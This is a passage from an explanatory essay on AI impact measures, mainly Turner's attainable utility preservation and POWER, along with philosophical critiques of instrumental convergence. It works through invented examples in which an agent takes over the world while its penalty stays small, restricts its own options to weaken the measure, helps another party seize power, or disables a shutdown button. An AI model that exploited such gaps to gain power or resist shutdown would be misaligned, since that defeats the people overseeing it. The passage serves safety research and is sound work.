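The 2018 definition can give an even lower figure because it counts a fixed number of future steps instead of discounting them. If a goal requires control only by the end of a thousand steps, and the takeover needs ten, a single pause does not reduce the agent's ability to achieve that goal, so the difference is zero.

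Shah suggested one way a better definition might start from contested power. In a world with several agents, no agent can be "larger" than its surroundings, so none can have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen. Agents could then be genuinely surprised, and power could really pass from one agent to another. Neither Shah nor Turner developed the suggestion in that discussion.

### Whether a small penalty is still enough

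A total of 0.095 can still deter the agent because the deterrent depends on the ratio between this total and the impact of the small reference action. With the earlier reference impact of 0.001 and impact budget of 10, the scaled penalty is about 9.5. On these figures, the objection removes most of the penalty, but the agent still rejects the takeover.

A more patient agent would decide differently. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the ten differences add up to only about 0.001, and the scaled penalty is about 0.1. The same agent would incur that penalty for making a single paperclip, if the reference impact stayed at 0.001.

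Turner would expect the reference impact to fall too. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers an agent that suddenly gains a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Because the agent keeps re-estimating the reference impact, Turner expected its scaled penalties, and so its impact budget, to stay roughly the same. It might make several times as many paperclips as before, but only by using the budget more efficiently.

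This probably helps in the ten-step example. Making a paperclip and doing nothing both delay the takeover by one step, so the delay cancels out of the comparison. That leaves only the loss of a little wire and energy, which should matter very little to an agent that can have the whole world's supply whenever it likes. For the patient agent, the reference impact would have to fall from 0.001 to below 0.0001 before the penalty exceeded 1, which seems plausible.

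But Turner gave no calculation to show that the penalty for an assured takeover and the reference impact shrink together. The penalty depends on how patient the agent is, and the reference impact depends on how much losing a few grams of wire would reduce the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Designers would have to check the ratio for each agent, and if both quantities were close to zero, they would be comparing two very small estimates.

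### Turner's 2020 revision

Turner's other answer was to redesign the penalty. A post in the 2020 series started from a version of AUP with one auxiliary goal:

penalty = λ × |Q(action) − Q(nothing)| / Q(nothing)

Here λ is the penalty weight, which designers choose, and Q is the agent's attainable utility for the auxiliary goal, including any reward it earns in the current step. Turner first considered survival as the auxiliary goal and thought it would correctly penalise gathering resources and taking over the world. But Turner worried that a very capable agent could become much better at its own goal while its measured ability to survive stayed the same, and four changes followed.

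Turner returned to the 2018 idea of tracking only the agent's primary goal, so that in theory the proxy and the ability are the same thing. One might object that the agent no longer pursues its original goal, since it now maximises that goal minus a penalty. Turner answered that subtracting a penalty can only lower the score, so a limit on the agent's ability to achieve the original goal also limits its ability to achieve the penalised one.

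**The penalty now ignores immediate reward.** If the penalty uses the agent's own goal, Q includes the reward the agent earns in the current step, so the formula would penalise the agent for doing its job. Turner removed that reward and compared only what the agent can expect to earn from the next step on. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much reward as it can within a single step.

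The new formula divides the penalty by the disadvantage of inaction, which is the amount the agent would lose by pausing for one step. If the agent would lose nothing, it does nothing. The old formula divided by Q(nothing), which grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty shrank when it mattered most. Turner also argued that equal changes in attainable utility don't mean equal changes in power. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, while getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. And an extremely capable agent locked in a box may lose very little attainable utility, since it expects to get out. Turner asked whether anything short of an actual shutdown ever changes the best such an agent could do by much, which is the objection that a capable agent had the power all along.

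This measure penalises only increases in the agent's ability to pursue its own goal. The 2018 measure also penalised losses, because a loss for an auxiliary goal could mean that the agent was using up the world's resources. But an agent that deliberately settles for a modest plan gives up some of its ability to pursue its own goal, and Turner did not want to discourage that.

The result is:

penalty = λ × max(V(after acting) − V(after pausing), 0) / (V(now) − Q(pausing))

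V is the agent's attainable utility for its own goal in a given situation. The "max" turns any decrease into zero.

### The revised penalty in the ten-step example

Suppose control of the world is worth 1 to the agent's own goal. With k steps left, a step forward brings V to 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ and a pause leaves it at 0.99ᵏ, so the numerator is 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.01. The agent loses 0.99ᵏ × 0.01 by pausing, which is the denominator. The ratio is 1/0.99, so the penalty for each step is about 1.01λ. If control is worth 100 instead of 1, the numerator and denominator are both a hundred times larger and the penalty per step is the same.

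The penalty also no longer depends on whether the power is assured or contested. If each pause carries a 50% chance of losing the opportunity, the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, and the penalty for a step is still 1.01λ. The revision therefore fixes the fault that the table above shows, because the penalty for a takeover can no longer become small when the agent is patient or when nobody is able to stop it.

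The penalty is constant when an agent follows its best plan and would earn nothing in the current step whether it acts or pauses. V(now) is then the discount factor times V(after acting), and Q(pausing) is the discount factor times V(after pausing). The bottom of the fraction is therefore always 0.99 times the top, whatever the plan is about. The penalty now measures how closely the agent is following its best plan rather than how much power a step brings.

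In a second invented example, an agent's best available plan is to build a small factory, which takes ten steps and is worth 0.3, or about 0.27 today. The ten steps subtract about 9.7λ after discounting, exactly as much as the ten steps of a takeover, so the agent builds the factory only if λ is below about 0.028.

If the agent can choose between the factory and the takeover but has materials for only one, the takeover is its best plan, so each step towards it incurs a penalty of 1.01λ. Work on the factory brings the takeover no closer and leaves V the same as a pause would, so it incurs no penalty. With λ at 0.07, the takeover is worth about 0.90 − 0.68, or 0.22, and the agent builds the factory. This is the mild behaviour Turner wanted. But with the same λ, the agent that can only build the factory does nothing.

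Turner's procedure for choosing λ starts with a large value and lowers it slowly until the agent does something reasonably useful. Designers who did this with the weaker agent might stop at 0.025, where it builds its factory. If that agent later became able to take over the world, it would do so, because the total penalty for the ten steps would be about 0.24 and the reward would be worth 0.90 today. Turner's guarantee that the procedure avoids catastrophe requires the penalty for a catastrophic plan to be, for example, at least ten times the penalty for the most impactful reasonable plan, but here the two penalties are equal.

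One critic of the revision raised a related point, asking how such an agent could do anything that brings a reward only later. A robot that has to move its arm towards a wire before it can make a paperclip gets no reward for moving the arm, so it might stay still to minimise its impact. Turner replied that the agent maximises its total reward over time, so it can accept an unrewarded step that leads to a later reward. That is correct, provided that the later reward outweighs the penalties incurred on the way to it.

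Shah thought dropping the auxiliary goals removed most of AUP's appeal. The revised rule amounted to pursuing a goal without pursuing it in the long term, which Shah considered a poor proxy for power. It seemed closer to satisficing, in which an agent accepts any result that is good enough, or quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. Shah preferred either of those methods because they are easier to understand.

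Turner and Shah also disagreed about whether the idea makes sense even informally. Turner imagined telling a factory manager to make many paperclips in a month, but with the threat of being fired for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also contrasted a plan to make ten paperclips a day with a plan that makes the same ten but also takes over the planet and a paperclip conglomerate, which could make millions but never does. Shah replied that the instruction to the manager is clear only because it names particular things the manager must not do. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the workers stay longer, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner thought these were good questions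 and had no answer ready.

Turner's two plans are the right test for a measure of power because they produce the same number of paperclips, but only one produces a singleton. The objection is that a sufficiently capable agent has nearly the same attainable utility under both plans.

Krakovna objected that the revised penalty loses the ability to prevent side effects such as broken vases. AUP with random auxiliary goals can prevent them by penalising losses, but a penalty on the agent's gains for its own goal can't, even in principle. In Krakovna's example of an AI that designs viruses, the revised formula would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape. Krakovna also suspected that a formula with so many separate repairs had other undiscovered faults.

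One such fault was already known. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied how AUP can fail, showed that if an agent can restrict its own future actions, its measured ability can still differ from its real ability under the revised formula. Turner largely agreed, and expected the exact definition of inaction to be the next weak point.

At the end of the series, Turner gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains for the agent's own goal is better than penalising gains for other goals. In a later reply to Krakovna, Turner accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments that the equations don't work as well as one would like. Turner still thought the equations close certain loopholes, and suggested that returning to random goals or using a different baseline might help with the rest.

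## The objection that the measure watches the wrong holder of power

AUP tracks what one agent could achieve, but Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a coalition, a government or a machine that nobody has built yet. An AI could therefore help put someone else in charge of the world without changing what it could achieve itself.

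Suppose an AI that drafts contracts for five shipping companies advises them to merge under a single board. They do, and the board comes to control every major port and eventually the governments that depend on those ports. The AI still drafts contracts. If its attainable utility for mapping the sea floor is 0.20 with or without the merger, and its attainable utility for each of its other auxiliary goals is also unchanged, the penalty for giving the advice is zero.

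This case weakens the safeguard that designers hoped to build on Turner's original remark. They want to prevent any takeover their system brings about, and the people under the board's rule are no better off just because the ruler isn't an AI. The case isn't a counterexample to the remark itself, which was about an agent making itself a singleton.

Turner anticipated part of this problem in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He argued that creating a high-impact successor has about as much impact as being that successor, because AUP does not depend on who is to blame. For example, if the agent builds a machine that uses up the world's steel, AUP penalizes the agent because the agent can no longer use that steel.

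The penalty therefore depends on how the new ruler treats the agent. It would be large under a ruler who might switch the agent off or use up its materials, and small under one who leaves it alone, even if both treat everyone else equally badly. A very capable agent is a more hopeful case, because it might find one board easier to influence than five. The merger would then raise its attainable utilities, and therefore the penalty.

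AUP also doesn't count any takeover that would happen without the agent, because that takeover is part of the baseline. This is sensible for a measure of the agent's own impact, but it means the agent gets no credit for preventing a coup, and incurs a penalty if preventing it would change the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

### When an agent restricts its own options

The problem Armstrong identified in the revised formula applies to AUP in general. A penalty that depends on an agent's future options becomes weaker if the agent can restrict those options. Turner wondered whether some design would give an agent no incentive to restrict them.

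Turner thought this was a fault in the design, not in the concept. Critics had repeatedly said that some problem doomed AUP, and each time the problem had turned out to come from a design choice that could be changed. Turner appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after n successes and no failures as (n + 1)/(n + 2). For example, if designers had fixed ten problems out of ten, the rule would put their chance of fixing the next one at 11/12, or about 92%.

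The rule assumes that the next problem is like the earlier ones, but this one remained after all the earlier fixes. Turner accepted this as evidence that the problem was harder, but only weak evidence.

Turner also asked why an agent would build something that limits its pursuit of its own goal. This argument is strongest for the 2020 revision, which tracks the agent's primary goal, because a limit that lowers the penalty should also lower what the agent can achieve. But Turner did not prove that the agent always loses more from such a limit than it gains from the lower penalty, and wrote that the revised penalty did not fully solve the problem. Until someone finds a design that avoids the flaw Armstrong identified, a low penalty is weak evidence that an agent has gained little power.

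### Why Turner measured the agent instead of people

One response to both problems is to measure what people can do. If the shipping board's rule leaves millions of people less able to pursue their goals, a measure of their abilities should fall, no matter who rules or what happens to the AI.

Turner had considered this and decided against it. In the comments on a later post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), a reader pointed out that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to work out how much an action affects people. The reader asked what an impact measure would add once researchers had made the necessary progress on teaching values to machines. Another reader answered that a slightly wrong primary goal could be catastrophic, while an impact measure with a slightly wrong list of goals to preserve might still protect most of what people want. Turner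 agreed that measuring the effect on people directly looked hard, and suggested asking instead why an AI would have an incentive to harm them. Turner's answer was that the AI would seek power to achieve its own goal, which makes the AI's own power the natural thing to limit.

Another difficulty is that people can be wrong about their own abilities. One commenter described people who believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. An AI that preserves how well these people expect to do has a reason to keep them deceived, while one that preserves how well they will really do has to decide what it means for a ghost to be happy. Turner added the example of a driver who is about to realise that the car is heading for a cliff. Realising this would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve, so an AI that protects the estimate should distract them.

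Measuring the AI's ability is a good substitute for measuring people's ability when both depend on the same things. If an AI takes over a region's electricity supply, it becomes more able to pursue most goals and the region's people become less able. A penalty on the AI's gain protects the people, even if the AI has no information about what they wanted the electricity for. The substitute fails when people lose something that the AI doesn't need, such as the right to vote.

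AUP can give the right answer even when human and machine power move in opposite directions. A reader described an agent that could almost certainly seize control, but that people would otherwise soon confine to a box, where it could achieve much less. The reader thought AUP would penalise confinement more, since seizing control would preserve the agent's abilities. Turner replied that seizing control gets the heavy penalty, because AUP's baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing, which in this case is confinement. The baseline protects people here only because they were already going to confine the agent.

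Shah had a different objection to measuring what people can attain. If the formula penalised every change in it, he argued, the AI would never help people do anything. A new medicine greatly increases what patients can do, so the penalty for inventing it would be very large. Shah thought AUP would have the same problem to the extent that the agent's ability tracks human ability.

Turner replied that human approval makes up for this. An AUP agent avoids actions that would make people more likely to switch it off, so it should prefer impacts that people welcome. Shah found this reassuring but incomplete. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, the agent could not deflect it, even if the agent knew everyone wanted it to.

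Penalising only losses in human ability would remove Shah's objection, since helping people would then carry no penalty. But an action can help some people and harm others, so designers also need to know how one person's power affects another's.

### Power among several players

Jacob Stavrianos worked on this question with Turner. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, started from a definition that Turner had used for a single agent, in which POWER is the best score an agent could reach, averaged over goals drawn at random. With several agents, the best score also depends on what the others do. Their definition therefore holds everyone else's behaviour fixed:

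POWER(i) = average over i's possible goals of [the best expected reward i could get, given how the others play]

They then considered constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The players' POWER adds up to at least c, and it equals c if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

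Total POWER can't be lower than c. A player's best available action is at least as good as the one they take, so each player's POWER is at least their expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to c. Total POWER is higher than c if any player is making a mistake, because that player could still correct the mistake and the others could still exploit it.

A simple coin game shows the difference. Ann and Bob each put down a coin. Ann wins 1 if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 if they don't. If both always play heads, Ann wins every time and has a POWER of 1. Bob's POWER is also 1, because he could win every time by switching to tails. The total is 2, although only one of them can win. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0.5 whatever they do, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1.

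POWER is therefore scarce among players who make no mistakes. An event that raises one player's POWER and leaves c the same must lower the other players' total POWER by the same amount. Turner had expected the total to be constant however people played, and was surprised that it wasn't. One commenter thought the result was obvious. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it odd that a group has more total power when everyone plays badly, and suggested counting only each player's share of the total. Turner thought this would hide the fact that a bad player gives opponents more opportunities.

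The theorem supports Turner's choice of proxy in a world with two sides, an AI and humanity, that want opposite things and play well. Whatever the AI gains, people lose, so designers only need to measure the AI's POWER. With three sides, that measurement can miss a shift in power between the other two. Suppose an AI has a POWER of 0.2, a general has 0.3 and everyone else together has 0.5. After a coup that the AI helped to plan, the general has 0.7 and everyone else has 0.1. The total is still 1, so everyone else lost what the general gained, but measuring only the AI would not detect this because its POWER is still 0.2.

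Most of life is not constant-sum either. One commenter pointed out that a new idea can create options that nobody had before. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that POWER is not scarce at all when everyone has the same goals. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesized that scarcity depends on how far the players' goals conflict, but the general relationship remained unproved.

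### Two ways to measure what a person can do

Before settling on this definition, Turner considered defining power as the ability to enforce your will against everyone else's best efforts. Turner decided that this "wasn't quite right", but a more recent proposal uses a similar definition.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studied a person who consults an AI that can only give advice. He defined the person's power as the scores they can guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the AI tells them. Formally, the guarantee for a goal u is the maximum, over the person's strategies, of the minimum expected score over the AI's messages. Oberman considers it an advantage over POWER that this definition needs no assumption about which goals are likely.

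In Oberman's model, a fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and the AI's own messages change ε:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0, a person who starts fully independent follows the advice in about 65% of their behaviour after ten rounds. If they want something that takes one correct action, and bad advice would prevent it, their guarantee falls from 1 to about 0.35. Oberman proved that a higher ε never raises any of the person's guarantees if the AI can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. In his worked example, an AI rewarded for approval in each round has no reason to build reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

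Judging a takeover by a guarantee can give very different results from judging it by a measure like POWER. Suppose a person wants to open a school and would succeed 90% of the time unless someone forbade it. The invented figures below apply both ideas to a machine that could seize control.

| Situation | Ability, given how the machine behaves | Ability guaranteed whatever the machine does |
|---|---|---|
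| No machine could take over | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A machine could take over but has not | 0.9 | 0 |
| The machine rules and allows schools | 0.9 | 0 |
| The machine rules and forbids schools | 0 | 0 |

If the machine takes control but still allows schools, neither figure changes when it does so. The guarantee falls earlier, when the machine becomes able to take over. This is the objection that a capable agent had the power all along, seen from the side of the people who lack it. The figure based on expected behaviour falls only if the machine forbids schools, or when someone correctly predicts that it will. A penalty based on the guarantee could therefore deter people from building such a machine, but not deter the machine from taking over. A penalty based on expected behaviour would deter only harmful takeovers.

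Neither column covers cases where people keep an ability but stop using it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, measures outcomes instead of capacities for this reason. It counts a user as disempowered if their public comment no longer reflects their own values, even though they could still have written a different one. To protect privacy, the study examined only single chat transcripts, so it could not track a gradual change in who governs.

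### Whose power counts

An AI that protects one person's power may reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated people on small grids. An assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much a person's choice of actions determines what happens next, and compared it with its level under an assistant that acted at random.

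The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four types of assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the type of assistant and its objective. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. The lowest came from an assistant with the same abilities that maximised the user's empowerment. Some assistants did harm without interfering, by leaving a bystander trapped in a corner that the user never needed to reach.

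Yang and colleagues argue that AUP could miss such losses because it measures the agent's own ability to satisfy its auxiliary goals. They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward.

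A plain sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another person's loss. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham wanted a formula that would resist this. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving an AI no goal except to increase human power, which they define as roughly the number of goals a person can reach:

power in bits = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching the goal)²

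The sum runs over all the person's possible goals, so the AI doesn't need to know which one they have. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes, can reach each outcome with probability 1/2. Squaring each probability gives 1/4, and the four squares add up to 1, which gives 0 bits. Squaring therefore rewards an AI for making people's options reliable.

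The formula combines people by adding up 1 divided by each person's sum, and the AI tries to keep this total low. If two people have two certain options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2, or 1. If the AI leaves one person with a single option and gives the other a million, the total rises to just over 1, which is worse by the AI's own standard.

The protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people with two options each, the total is 1.5. If one is left with a single option and the others get five each, the total falls to 1.4, which is an improvement under the formula. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows more generally that, with an inequality setting of ξ, no gain to k people with one bit each can make up for taking another person's last bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. The 2025 version sets ξ to 1, which protects a person against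 one beneficiary. Protecting them against a thousand would require a setting of about 10.

Even the lower setting rules out the general's coup. If a ruler leaves a million people with one option each instead of two, the total rises from 500,000 to a million, and nothing the ruler gains can offset that. This loss counts whether the ruler is a general, a shipping board or an AI, so the formula avoids the problem of the wrong holder. It also avoids Shah's objection, because it rewards a new medicine instead of penalising it.

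The experimental evidence is still slight. In all five training runs in a small grid world, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a simulated person could pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The test involved only one robot and one person, so it could not show what happens when people compete for power. The method also needs a model of how people behave, which AUP was designed not to need. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in this model could lead to "wishful thinking", and that in very large settings it may be unclear who counts as human.

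The formula does not count the AI's own power, and the AI might gain more power than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham find that their AI would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless it expected people to press the button too often or its help was too valuable to interrupt. They also mention using human power as a constraint, so that an AI with some other goal could never let human power fall, but note that there might be no plan that satisfies such a rule.

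Their formula would not stop an AI from becoming a singleton if its rule gave people more options. An AI that maximises human power would even have a reason to become one.

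## The objection that power does not serve most goals

Turner expected a takeover to change the measure, on the premise that power helps with most goals. The objections about capable agents and other rulers are compatible with this premise, but several philosophers doubt the arguments for it. If they are right, a takeover might barely change the measure when the auxiliary goals are chosen at random.

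Instrumental convergence includes two claims, and the force of the criticisms depends on which one they refute. The first is that agents with many different goals will seek power. The second is that whoever gains supreme power can do more for many different goals. For example, a monk who inherits a bank can fund more projects than before, even if he wants nothing to do with money. An impact measure based on attainable utility needs only the second claim, because attainable utility is the score an agent could reach for a goal if it tried, whether or not it wants to.

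Bostrom's statement of the thesis treats the prediction as a consequence of the claim about ability. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates them, calling the claim about ability Goal Realization and the prediction Goal Pursuit. He adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the prediction that many agents would pursue instrumental values far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

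### Resources that any goal can use

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one of the earliest formal models of convergence in 2015. Thorstad (2024) describes and criticises the model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

The model splits the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among them. It has a separate utility function for each region and maximises their sum. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes returns more.

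They proved three theorems. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, its best plan never gets worse by adding actions there that return more resources than they use, provided the agent has the resources to carry them out. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. This also holds for a region the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

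Their example is a universe made of bits. At each step, the agent scores points for every 1, weighted by how much it cares about the region. It can destroy a 1 to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere. Suppose the region where people live has a weight of 1 and a distant region has a weight of 3. If the agent destroys a 1 where people live and uses the energy to make a 1 in the distant region, it loses 1 point per step and gains 3. It will therefore keep doing this as long as the distant region has 0s.

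Thorstad replies that the result depends on the weights, which designers would presumably set. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources towards people. This is a good reply to the prediction about choice, but it doesn't address the claim about ability. A unit of energy can improve any region that contains a 0, whichever region the agent cares about. But this is true only because the model assumes that energy works everywhere. The model doesn't show that control of the real world is as versatile.

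### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to derive convergence from the structure of an agent's surroundings. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with the quantity that Stavrianos and Turner later extended to several players:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V(R, s) − R(s)]

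In this formula, s is the agent's current state and γ is the discount factor. A goal R assigns a reward to every state, and V(R, s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get for that goal, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the remaining total into a reward per step. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.6 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 6. Subtracting the current 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 1/9 gives 0.6 again.

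Suppose an agent must choose between two paths and can't turn back. The left path leads to one room and the right path to a choice of two, and the agent will stay for good in whichever room it enters. A goal gives each room a random score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The room on the left scores 1/2 on average, while the better of the two rooms on the right scores 2/3. In general, the best of n rooms scores n/(n + 1) on average. The right path is also the better choice for two thirds of goals, because each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best and two of them are on the right.

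These figures assume that goals are no more likely to favor one room than another. If nearly every goal gave its highest score to the left room, the left hallway would have more POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each set of goals with its shuffled versions, which swap the scores between states. Suppose a goal scores the left room 10 and the two right rooms 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these scores to the three rooms, and only two give the 10 to the left room.

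Their theorem generalises this count. Suppose one state's options include a copy of another's, once some states' labels are swapped. Then, for any probability distribution over goals, at least as many of its shuffled versions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Under further conditions, the action that leads to more options is also optimal at least as often, in the same sense. Agents that maximise long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state with no exit.

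Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

If POWER and the 2018 penalty use the same distribution of goals, the average change that the penalty measures can't be smaller than the change in POWER. This is because gains for some goals can cancel losses for others in POWER, but not in the penalty. If a takeover raises average ability from 1/2 to 3/4 compared with doing nothing, the average change is at least 1/4. With the earlier reference impact of 0.001 and impact budget of 10, the scaled penalty is then at least 25. But the theorem only shows which state has more POWER for most shuffled versions. It doesn't guarantee a difference of any particular size.

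The same theory also shows that an agent won't always choose the action that leaves it most able to achieve goals in general. In one of the environments that Turner and colleagues describe, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of goals. It gives the agent access to an extra end state, but it is a detour for every goal that is best served by one of the others. Predicting the agent's choice from POWER alone would therefore usually be wrong, even though POWER correctly ranks what the agent could do.

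Another problem is that the definition assumes perfect planning. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery for any reader, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest a version of POWER based on the best plan the agent knows about. In their example, an agent acts at random at first, then learns how to reach three end states, and finally learns how to reach all five. If scores are random as before, this version of its POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6, although its surroundings stay the same. This version is close to Turner's informal view that power consists of opportunities an agent could notice and use.

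### Agents that do not act optimally

Turner and Tadepalli extended the prediction to agents that are far from optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to set A can be converted into n settings that lead to set B, and no two conversions produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many shuffled settings lead to B as to A.

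One example uses the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost will kill it, while going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Suppose a procedure chooses the direction using a dial with six positions, where position 1 sends the player to the ghost and the other five send it to the fruit. The procedure optimises nothing, but five of its six settings keep the player alive. A procedure that sends the player into the ghost at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

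Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since a general system should be able to do many tasks. If so, the prediction about choice would apply to realistic agents as well as ideal ones. Extending the prediction this way adds little to the claim about ability, which is about what an agent could do for a goal rather than how it chooses between options.

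### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try. In Turner's sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if those goals are to save the whales or drink green tea.

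He also questions how much we can learn about a real agent by shuffling its goals. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the man could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are also possible, far more of the shuffled versions favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI with reasonably good training might reliably learn to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, even if most shuffled versions of its values favour survival.

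Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that some shuffled versions are more likely than others, but thought it might still be hard to find rewards without bad incentives. Thorstad's evidence for optimism includes a conversation in which GPT-4o refused, on moral grounds, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer when asked, but it is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act.

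An impact measure can avoid this dispute because designers can draw the auxiliary goals at random, even though they don't draw the AI's own goal that way. The assumption that Thorstad finds unrealistic would then be true of the auxiliary goals by construction.

His Dreamland example is a more serious problem for the claim about ability. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing except count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent would prefer to enter it under most shuffled goals. Either designers have found an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict whether the agent would avoid shutdown.

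With nine dream states, each with its own random score, an agent in Dreamland has a POWER of 0.9. This is more than the 2/3 it would have in the hallway with two rooms, even though an agent counting sheep has no influence on the world. POWER therefore depends on how finely a model divides the world into states, and on whether the goals score those states differently. An impact measure would have the same fault if its auxiliary goals scored such states differently.

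### What randomly selected desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the prediction about choice. He imagines an agent that assigns a random value to each possible world. The values are independent of one another, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. Given any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

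Biases appear when there are more options or when the agent makes several choices in a row. One bias is towards leaving less to chance. An action that is certain to lead to one world has that world's value, while an action that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability has the average of their values. Averages are seldom extreme, so among several actions, the certain one is more likely to have the highest value. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

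The bias towards having more choices later arises because an agent with more options can expect to do better at a random goal, so it supports the claim about ability. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, also relies on this bias and on the one towards keeping one's desires. But Thorstad reports Gallow's further point that disempowering humanity might remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

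This matters less because the 2018 measure counts losses as well as gains. If a takeover helped half of all goals and harmed the other half equally, an agent with a randomly chosen goal would be as likely to avoid it as to attempt it, but the measure would still penalise the takeover heavily.

Gallow finds no bias towards survival partly because he assumes that an AI could want to die or never to have existed. In an online discussion, he pointed out that people can want these things. Turner's 2018 definition excludes such goals from the auxiliary list, because an agent that is off scores 0 on every goal in the list. Survival therefore affects the measure whether or not a randomly chosen desire would lead an AI to want it.

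*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, raises a separate objection to the idea that agents will keep their present goals. It argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter called this a debate over words. The commenter was worried about systems that want something as firmly as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not people call it a goal. The dispute doesn't affect the measure, which is based on what the agent could do for each goal on a fixed list of auxiliary goals, even if the agent has changed its own.

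*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence gives little reason to expect catastrophic resistance to shutdown without substantial further assumptions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) accepts that such critiques increase the need for evidence, but does not accept that they remove the concern.

### Absolute power

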